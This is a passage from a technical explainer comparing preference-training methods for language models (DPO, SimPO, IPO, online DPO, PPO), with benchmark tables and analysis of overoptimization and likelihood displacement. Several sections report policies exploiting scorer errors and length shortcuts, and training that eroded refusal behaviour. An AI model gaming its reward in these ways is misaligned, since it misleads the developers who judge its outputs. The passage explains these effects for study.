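where |y| is the number of tokens in the response. (The paper writes β for s, but s is not the strength of a KL penalty.) With s at 2.5 and γ at 0.5, the worked pair has rewards of −2.5 and −2.75. The lead of 0.25 is only half the target, so the gradient weight is 0.56, whereas DPO had already reduced it to 0.33.

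They argue that DPO's implicit reward doesn't match how a model writes, because generation involves no reference policy. In almost half of the training pairs that a DPO model ordered correctly by implicit reward, the rejected response still had the higher average log-probability. This mismatch is real but isn't clearly a fault, because the ideal policy π* reweights the reference policy. If a good response starts out a thousand times rarer than a mediocre one and its reward is 0.2 higher, it should still be 135 times rarer after training with β at 0.1.

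Meng and colleagues compared the methods on models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. The table shows win rates against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for the judge's preference for long answers. "Base" means they did the supervised fine-tuning themselves, and "instruct" means they started from a developer's finished chat model.

| Method | Mistral 7B, base | Mistral 7B, instruct | Llama 3 8B, base | Llama 3 8B, instruct |
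|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 8.4% | 17.1% | 6.2% | 26.0% |
| DPO | 15.1% | 26.8% | 18.2% | 40.3% |
| ORPO | 14.7% | 24.5% | 12.2% | 28.5% |
| SimPO | 21.5% | 32.1% | 22.0% | 44.7% |

SimPO led DPO by 4 to 6 points, and ORPO scored below DPO in all four columns. The ORPO figures come from a rival group, Meng and colleagues, though they tuned every method. They also started ORPO from a fine-tuned model because that worked better than starting from a pretrained one. That weakens the main practical reason to use ORPO, which is to avoid a separate fine-tuning stage. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (2025) gives a possible explanation. ORPO's penalty already contains a term that raises the probability of the preferred response, so the imitation term may be redundant and a separate fine-tuning stage may work better.

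SimPO drops the reference policy, but it also averages log-probabilities over response length and adds a margin, so its lead over DPO doesn't show that dropping the reference improves the policy. Setting the margin to zero lowered SimPO's win rate on the Mistral base model from 21.5% to 16.8%, just above DPO. Removing the length averaging instead lowered it to 11.9%, well below DPO, and the model wrote long, repetitive text.

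These experiments also used a reward model. For the instruct columns, Meng and colleagues had each model write five responses to every prompt, and a separate ranking model picked the best and the worst to make a pair. Their strongest model, based on Gemma 2 9B, used a better reward model for this step. In September 2024, that Gemma model ranked first among models under 10 billion parameters on Chatbot Arena, where users vote between anonymous answers. The reward model took up no memory during training, but any ranking errors could still reach the policy through the pairs.

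SimPO cut running time by about 20% and peak memory by about 10% compared with an ordinary DPO implementation. These savings are close to those expected from the counts above, where the reference policy accounts for two of DPO's eight units of work and 2N of its 20N bytes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts the memory saving at 70 to 140 GB for a 70B model and says this lets developers train larger models on the same hardware. But the policy takes 1,260 GB in training, so the model could be only about a ninth larger. Storing the reference log-probabilities in advance also frees the same memory, without changing the loss.

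The guide also warns that a policy without a reference can drift or collapse more easily, though it gives no experiment to support this. Meng and colleagues accept that SimPO could in principle reach a low loss while its answers get worse. They saw no collapse in well-tuned runs, and the KL divergence stayed fairly small, which they attribute to a low learning rate and varied data. But they measured the divergence on preferred responses from a held-out dataset, so the policy could have moved far towards other kinds of text without changing that figure much.

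## Which problems remain without a reward model

DPO removes the reward model from memory, but it still fits a reward to people's choices. That reward is now part of the policy, so label errors and shortcuts can still reach the policy, and the developer has no separate reward model to test before training it. When DPO trains on fixed pairs, nothing scores the new responses that the policy learns to write, whereas PPO scores them during training. A developer can have the policy write responses during DPO training too, but then something has to judge them, often a reward model.

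### The same labels, without a separate score

A wrong label does as much damage to DPO's loss as to a reward model's. Suppose a labeler clicked the wrong button on a pair where the policy's implicit reward puts the better response ahead by 2. The loss counts this as a margin of −2 and gives the pair's gradient a weight of 0.88, compared with 0.12 if the label were correct. Once the policy ranks most pairs correctly, a mislabelled pair with a lead of this size therefore has about seven times the gradient weight of a correctly labelled one.

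In RLHF, the developer can look for such problems after training the reward model and before training the policy. They can check whether the reward model merely favours long answers, test it on deliberately bad ones, and retrain it if necessary. DPO has no separate reward model to check before training the policy.

After DPO training, the developer can still compute the implicit reward of any response, but it is a poor check on the policy because it is calculated from the policy's own probabilities. A padded answer that has become 10 nats more likely has an implicit reward of 1 at a β of 0.1, whether or not the padding improved it. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found little or no relationship between the quality of the policy's answers and either the training loss or how accurately DPO's implicit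 reward ranked pairs.

Policies trained without a reward model can still use length as a shortcut, too. Rafailov and colleagues tested how well a response's length alone predicted its log-ratio between the policy and the reference policy. Length was a better predictor in small models and in policies that had stayed close to the reference. They suspect that a policy with little capacity, or one kept close to the reference, relies on the simplest feature in the data. Adding a length correction to the loss changed the results but did not stop overoptimization, and may have made it worse.

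Disagreement between labelers remains a problem without a reward model. Liu and colleagues write in their survey of DPO that the standard method assumes everyone has the same preferences, which biases the policy towards the majority. One variant they describe, MinMax-DPO, picks the policy that minimizes the worst-off group's regret. But pairwise comparisons may not contain enough information to identify the groups. If each labeler judges one pair and the votes split evenly, there could be two groups with strong opposite preferences or a single group with no preference. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, cite a proof that identifying such groups requires rankings of at least three responses.

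### Overoptimization in direct methods

DPO has no separate proxy reward to compare with a gold reward, but it can still overoptimize, meaning that further training makes the answers worse. Rafailov and colleagues looked for this by plotting answer quality against the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy.

They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, using seven values of β for each of three losses. Besides DPO, they tested IPO (identity preference optimization) and SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration). All three losses depend on the margin z between the implicit rewards of the preferred and rejected responses:

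| Method | Loss for one pair | When the loss stops pushing the margin up |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | −log σ(z) | Never |
| SLiC | max(0, 1 − z) | At a margin of 1 |
| IPO | (z − 1)² | At a margin of 1, and it pulls larger margins back |

GPT-4 Turbo then compared each policy's summaries of 256 posts with the summaries in the dataset. For all three losses, the win rate rose with the KL divergence and then fell. Policies with a weak constraint peaked after the first quarter of the data, then got worse while their KL divergence kept growing. A quarter of the data is about 23,000 pairs, or 180 updates, and the learning rate was still warming up for the first 150. A developer who trains for one full epoch and keeps only the final model could end up with a much worse model than the best one from earlier in training.

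The 1-billion-parameter models drifted furthest and overoptimized almost immediately. The largest models were less prone to overoptimization, and with IPO they showed little or no decline.

Gao and colleagues' formula for separate reward models, d(a − b log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence, also fitted these results when the win rate was used in place of the gold reward. Its typical error was half that of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence, but a quadratic curve in d fitted about as well as the formula. The results are therefore stronger evidence that the win rate rises and then falls as d increases than that it follows this particular formula. With 256 prompts, each win rate has a margin of error of about 6 points. The rise and fall is more convincing because it recurred across losses and model sizes, and again with Gemma 2 2B on a dialogue dataset.

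IPO's advantage probably comes from its finite target margin. Preference datasets usually have one label per pair, so the loss treats the winner as preferred 100% of the time. No finite margin fits that exactly, and DPO's loss keeps falling as the margin grows, whatever β is. IPO aims for a margin of 1, which is a gap of 10 nats between the two log-ratios when β is 0.1. Raheja and Pochhi make the related point that DPO enforces its KL constraint only at the optimum, not during the optimization leading to it. A reward model trained on single labels has the same unbounded target, but its final scores are finite, and PPO's KL penalty then applies directly to the policy.

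DPO's loss also doesn't constrain responses that are missing from the data, as described in the previous section. Rafailov and colleagues tested this in a toy problem where a small recurrent network chose a path through a tree and the data contained a single preference between two paths. All three losses moved a large share of the probability to paths outside the data, at β values of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5. Repeated DPO runs gave visibly different results, as one would expect if many solutions fit the data equally well. One preference pair is an extreme case, but real datasets also cover only a tiny part of what a language model can write.

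### Likelihood displacement

DPO's loss depends on the difference between two log-ratios, so it can fall while both responses become less likely. The previous section followed a pair whose preferred response rose from a log-probability of −42 to −40. This table sets it beside another way of reaching the same loss, with β at 0.1:

| | Preferred response | Rejected response | Implicit rewards | Margin |
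|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −42 | −50 | 0 and 0 | 0 |
| Intended result | −40 | −55 | +0.2 and −0.5 | 0.7 |
| Displaced result | −45 | −60 | −0.3 and −1.0 | 0.7 |

In the last row, the policy is 20 times less likely to write the response that people preferred, a problem called likelihood displacement. In both cases the loss is 0.403 and the pair's weight in the next update is 0.332, so a developer who watches only the loss or the margin can't tell them apart. The lost probability has to go to other responses, and the loss doesn't determine which ones.

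Some decline in the likelihood of preferred responses is normal. Developers often fine-tune the reference policy on these responses first, so they resemble samples from the reference policy. The log-ratio of the trained policy to the reference policy, averaged over such samples, is the negative of a KL divergence, so it can't be positive. Any policy that moves away from the reference therefore makes these samples less likely on average. In the summarization experiments, win rates at first improved as the preferred responses became less likely, and fell only later.

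What matters is where the probability goes. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, studied this in about the simplest case possible, training a model with DPO on one prompt with one-word answers. The prompt gave a statement and the model had to say whether it agreed. The table shows the largest drop during training, averaged over ten prompts:

| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of the preferred word | Words that gained |
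|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Other spellings of "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |
| OLMo 1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Another spelling of "no", but also "Yes" |
| Gemma 2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Other spellings of "no", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |

The result in the first row is harmless because the answer still means yes. In the other three rows, training a model to prefer one of two similar answers made the opposite answer more likely.

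This follows from how a language model picks tokens. The more closely a token's vector matches the model's internal state, the more likely the token is. Training the model to prefer "No" over "Never" moves the state along the vector for "No" minus the vector for "Never". Suppose, with invented numbers, that each vector has one entry for negation and one for emphasis: "No" is (1, 0), "Never" is (1, 1) and "Yes" is (−1, −1). The difference between "No" and "Never" is (0, −1), because the negation they share cancels out. Moving the state by this difference lowers the match for "Never" by 1, leaves "No" unchanged and raises "Yes" by 1.

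For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity score for each pair. Let H_w be the sum of the model's internal state vectors over the tokens of the preferred response, and H_l the same sum for the rejected one. The centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) is

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l\rangle - \lVert H_w\rVert^2$$

A higher score means the model represents the two responses as more alike. Researchers ranked the pairs in a public dataset by this score and trained models on groups of 512 pairs from different parts of the ranking. The probability of the preferred responses always fell more in higher-scoring groups, and it rose in the lowest-scoring group. Overlap in wording between the two responses, which earlier work had suggested as the cause, barely predicted these changes.

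Displacement can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues tried to train two chat models to refuse unsafe prompts. Each model wrote two responses to each prompt, and a judge model marked refusals as preferred. The models already refused most of the time, so in over 70% of the pairs both responses were refusals, and a reward model chose between them. Training on these pairs reduced the refusal rate of Llama 3 8B Instruct from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of Gemma 2B from 80.5% to 54.8%. Refusals fell because the training lowered the probability of one refusal in favour of another, and that probability shifted to answers that complied.

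For general instruction following, DPO usually improves models, so displacement is probably mostly harmless there. The risk is greatest when both responses in a pair are good in the same way and the data doesn't include the bad alternative.

### Remedies for displacement

Choosing better pairs worked best in the refusal experiment. Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, and training then raised refusal rates instead of lowering them. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but when they kept more, training lowered refusal rates again. Computing the scores takes one forward pass over the data. However, discarding at least 85% of the pairs wastes a lot of work if people labelled them, and the experiment covered only one narrow task.

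Another remedy adds the ordinary language-modelling loss on the preferred response, which directly penalises a fall in its probability. Like filtering, this prevented the drop in refusals, but it increased refusals less. DPO-Positive (DPOP) adds a penalty only when the preferred response becomes less likely than it was under the reference policy. In the worked pair, the penalty would apply if the preferred response's log-probability were −45, but not if it were −40. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) argues that DPOP shares DPO's basic flaw. The rejected response's log-probability has no lower limit, so a large enough fall in it can reduce the loss whatever happens to the preferred response.

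Later work has tried to change the objective more deeply. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) shows that in a single update, probability can flow to a response outside the preference pair, particularly one that was already likely. The starting model therefore matters, because any bad habit left over from supervised fine-tuning is likely to gain probability. The paper proposes a two-level optimization to prevent this. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex $f$-Divergences* (2026) replaces the KL divergence in the derivation with other divergences, looking for those that keep the loss tractable without driving the probabilities of both responses in the pair towards zero. Researchers were still working on the derivation in 2026, which suggests that none of the simpler fixes had solved the problem.

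### Responses outside the data

Preference data cover a response well if the process that produced the data was reasonably likely to produce it. Raheja and Pochhi describe a theoretical result that methods like DPO, which train on fixed pairs, are guaranteed to find the best policy only if the data cover the responses of every policy that training might reach. Under the same result, online reinforcement learning needs coverage only of the best policy's responses. If a policy produces a response half the time and the data source produced it once in a million responses, the policy is 500,000 times more likely to produce it, and it is hard to see how any real dataset could rule out such policies.

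In the earlier case, the data compare only two of three possible responses, so DPO's loss leaves the third unconstrained. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* points out that if the reference policy never gives the third response, PPO won't produce it either, because the KL penalty would be infinite. With a real language model, the penalty is finite but still matters. If the reference policy gives the third response once in a million times, a policy that gives it 90% of the time has a KL divergence of about 12 nats. At a β of 0.1, that reduces its penalized reward by 1.2. This penalty would show up in PPO's training because PPO samples from the policy, and most of the samples would be the third response.

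In a network, the probabilities of all responses depend on the same weights, so training on some responses also changes the probabilities of others, for better or worse. But training provides no direct signal to correct the probability of a response that never appears in the data. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) proves this for a single update.

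Poor coverage may not be the main reason fixed data do worse in practice. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) cites experiments in which both online and offline methods overoptimized and the offline ones deteriorated more, but differences in coverage and data quality did not convincingly explain the gap. The paper suggests that regularization may be the cause, because DPO limits drift only on the responses in its data and the policy can still drift elsewhere. The paper proposes importance sampling, which reweights the old pairs to resemble what the policy would write now, much like the off-policy correction for reward models described earlier.

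HyPO, a hybrid method, trains on fixed preference pairs with DPO's loss and regularizes the policy directly with a KL penalty measured on responses the policy has just generated. The penalty needs no reward model because it uses only the probabilities from the policy and the reference policy. However, the policy must generate responses during training, so the developer can no longer compute all the reference log-probabilities in advance.

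### Online DPO and its memory

Online DPO keeps DPO's loss but trains on pairs of responses newly sampled from the policy. A reward model, a judge or a program usually picks the better response in each pair.

A separate scorer in online DPO can still be wrong about unfamiliar responses, and the policy can learn to exploit its errors. Online DPO avoids one source of PPO's instability, the arbitrary zero point and scale of the scores, because it uses only which of the two responses scored higher. However, this means a lead of 0.01, which is probably noise, counts as much as a lead of 5.

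The scorer also takes memory again. These figures use the earlier byte count for a 7B policy and leave out working memory:

| Set-up | What scores new responses | Memory for the models |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on fixed pairs, reference log-probabilities stored | Nothing | 126 GB |
| DPO on fixed pairs | Nothing | 140 GB |
| HyPO | Nothing, but the KL penalty applies to them | 140 GB |
| Online DPO with a rule-based checker | A program | 140 GB |
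| Online DPO with a 7B reward model | The reward model | 154 GB |
| Online DPO with a 70B judge | The judge | 280 GB |
| PPO with four 7B models | The reward model | 280 GB |

With a 7B reward model, online DPO takes the same amount of memory as GRPO with a reward model and a reference policy. With a 70B judge, it takes as much as PPO, which removes the memory saving that was one of the main reasons to use DPO. Every set-up from HyPO down also needs memory for the generation cache and time to generate.

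Working in large rounds avoids most of this. In iterative DPO, the policy writes responses to thousands of prompts, the developer unloads it and loads the judge, and training starts once the judge has finished. Peak memory is then what the larger of the two stages needs, instead of the sum of both. However, the preference pairs gradually go out of date during each round.

Responses can apparently get quite far out of date before it matters. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) compared offline DPO, online DPO, GRPO and a semi-online DPO in which the model that writes the responses receives the latest weights only occasionally. It tested them on tasks that a program can check and on tasks that it can't. Online DPO and GRPO performed about equally, and both did much better than offline DPO. Semi-online DPO came close to the fully online version. The choice between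 the DPO and GRPO losses therefore seems to matter much less than whether the responses are fresh.

*Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), a survey, points out that online preference training can use only the responses the policy produces. If the policy solves a problem 1% of the time, two attempts yield a usable pair (one right, one wrong) about 2% of the time, and eight attempts include a correct answer only about 8% of the time. A fixed dataset can instead include a correct answer from a stronger model or a person. Training on fresh responses also doesn't prevent displacement, which occurred in the refusal experiment even though the models being trained had written all the responses.

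It is also not obvious why fresh responses should help. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) points out that if the reward model learned from the same pairs DPO would have trained on, its scores on new responses add no information about human preferences. One possible answer is that judging responses is easier than writing them. A reward model may learn a sound rule from 60,000 pairs that a policy trained on the same pairs does not learn, and sampling then gives the policy many more examples of that rule. The objection doesn't apply when a program checks the answers, because each check adds new information.

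### PPO and DPO on the same data

The original DPO paper compared DPO with PPO on short texts and with limited tuning. Two studies in 2024 tested PPO more fairly. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* found that PPO did better overall on safety and programming, and that DPO did poorly when the preference data came from a different distribution than the starting model's outputs. A semi-online version of DPO also did better than the offline one. The comparison used ground-truth rewards and did not examine the reward model's role.

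Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, separated the ingredients more carefully. They started from TÜLU 2, a 13-billion-parameter model based on Llama 2, and trained it with DPO and with PPO on the same pairs from five datasets. PPO's reward model learned only from those pairs, and PPO used the same prompts. These are average scores on 11 benchmarks, where the starting model scored 56.8:

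| Preference data | DPO | PPO | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | +0.6 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 54.7 | 55.9 | +1.2 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 | +0.1 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | +0.3 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 | +1.2 |

PPO scored higher than DPO in every comparison, by an average of 0.7 points. But it needs twice the memory by the byte count (520 GB for four 13B models, compared with 260 GB for DPO), as well as time for generation.

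Differences on some individual skills were larger than the average, in both directions. PPO was better at programming on all five datasets, by 2.9 points on average. It was also 2.3 points better on safety, but that lead came entirely from Chatbot Arena, where DPO's safety score fell sharply. On the other four datasets, the two were nearly level. DPO was 2.5 points better on truthfulness. Ivison and colleagues noticed that models trained with PPO were far more likely to reason step by step on math problems, which may explain part of PPO's 1.3-point lead in reasoning.

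The data mattered much more than the algorithm. Across 14 datasets, DPO's average score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0. The worst dataset was a 2024 set of Chatbot Arena votes, which cut the safety score from 91.8 to 58.1. That safety loss alone accounts for the whole drop in the average below the starting model. About 9,000 pairs from HelpSteer did as well as 159,000 from HH-RLHF. In UltraFeedback, choosing pairs by an average of separate ratings for different qualities, instead of one overall rating, raised DPO's score from 60.3 to 61.0. Switching from DPO to PPO gave the same gain, but the change in ratings takes no extra memory.

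Better reward models improved the policy's average score little or not at all. Replacing the 13B reward model with a 70B one raised the average from 62.2 to 62.8 and required at least another 114 GB of memory. Most of the gain came from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where accuracy rose from 53% to 58%. Training the 13B reward model on more varied data raised its score on a reward model benchmark from 61.0 to 79.8, but the resulting policy's average was slightly lower, at 61.6.

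A separate reward model makes it possible to train on unlabelled prompts, which offline DPO can't do. With the 70B reward model and unlabelled prompts from GSM8K's training set, accuracy rose from 46% before preference training to 62%. But adding prompts can also lower scores. In a second test on Llama 3 8B, DPO averaged 64.1 and PPO with the 70B reward model averaged 65.8. (A sentence in the paper says DPO did better, but its table shows the reverse.) When mathematics and programming prompts were added, PPO's average fell to 58.9, below the 61.3 of the model it had started from.

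### Comparisons since 2024

PPO trains on fresh responses and scores them with a separate network, while offline DPO does neither, so the 0.7-point gap can't show which difference helps. The 2025 comparison of offline and online DPO is more informative because the loss stays the same. But it also changes where the labels come from, and labels from a rule-based checker are better as well as newer. Current evidence clearly shows that fresh responses help when the source of labels is reliable. It is much less certain how much they help when the labels come from a reward model trained on the same old pairs.

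Results on small models are closer. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) reports average scores over eight kinds of task, from mathematics to role-play:

| Method | SmolLM 3B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 4.84 | 6.33 |
| DPO | 4.70 | 6.45 |
| SimPO | 4.59 | 6.62 |
| ORPO | 4.70 | 2.12 |
| GRPO | 4.69 | 6.36 |
| PPO | 4.94 | 6.23 |

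PPO scored highest and SimPO lowest on SmolLM, but on Llama SimPO scored highest and PPO scored below the untrained model. Apart from ORPO's score on Llama, which looks like a failed run, the methods differ by less than half a point. Scores for each kind of task differ in steps of 0.05, which suggests that each is an average of about 20 ratings, so much of the variation could be chance. At least for small models, these results don't justify using PPO's extra networks.

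Besides lowering cost, a fixed dataset lets people label every pair before training and lets developers inspect and reuse the data. When one model writes responses and another judges them during training, nobody reads most of the pairs. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) acknowledges evidence that online methods may often do better but argues that offline training is still worth exploring, especially with methods that go beyond the original DPO.

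### What training recipes keep

Many open models of 2023 and 2024, including TÜLU 2, Zephyr and Mixtral-Instruct, used DPO for preference training. Ivison and colleagues, who had worked on TÜLU 2, nevertheless recommended PPO with a large reward model in their 2024 study. They suggested the smaller reward model for developers with limited computing power.

Reasoning models have moved toward rule-based rewards. Olmo 3 and GLM-4.5, the 2025 examples mentioned earlier, use them without a KL penalty, so they need neither a reward model nor a reference policy for tasks a program can check. A program can't check whether an essay is good or a refusal is polite, so that part of training still depends on preferences, from people or from a model. In the 2025 comparison of online and offline methods, training on only one of these two kinds of task did little for the other and sometimes harmed it. But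 a model already trained on one kind improved significantly when training continued on the other, which suggests doing the two in sequence.

Offline DPO remains attractive to small teams. *StatLLaMA* (2026), which describes a model specialized in statistics, first tried GRPO on two fine-tuned models and abandoned it as too unstable and complex, then got much better results applying DPO to three fine-tuned models. This is weak evidence about GRPO in general, since a team with more time to tune it might have succeeded, but the original DPO paper gave ease of tuning as its reason for removing the reward model.
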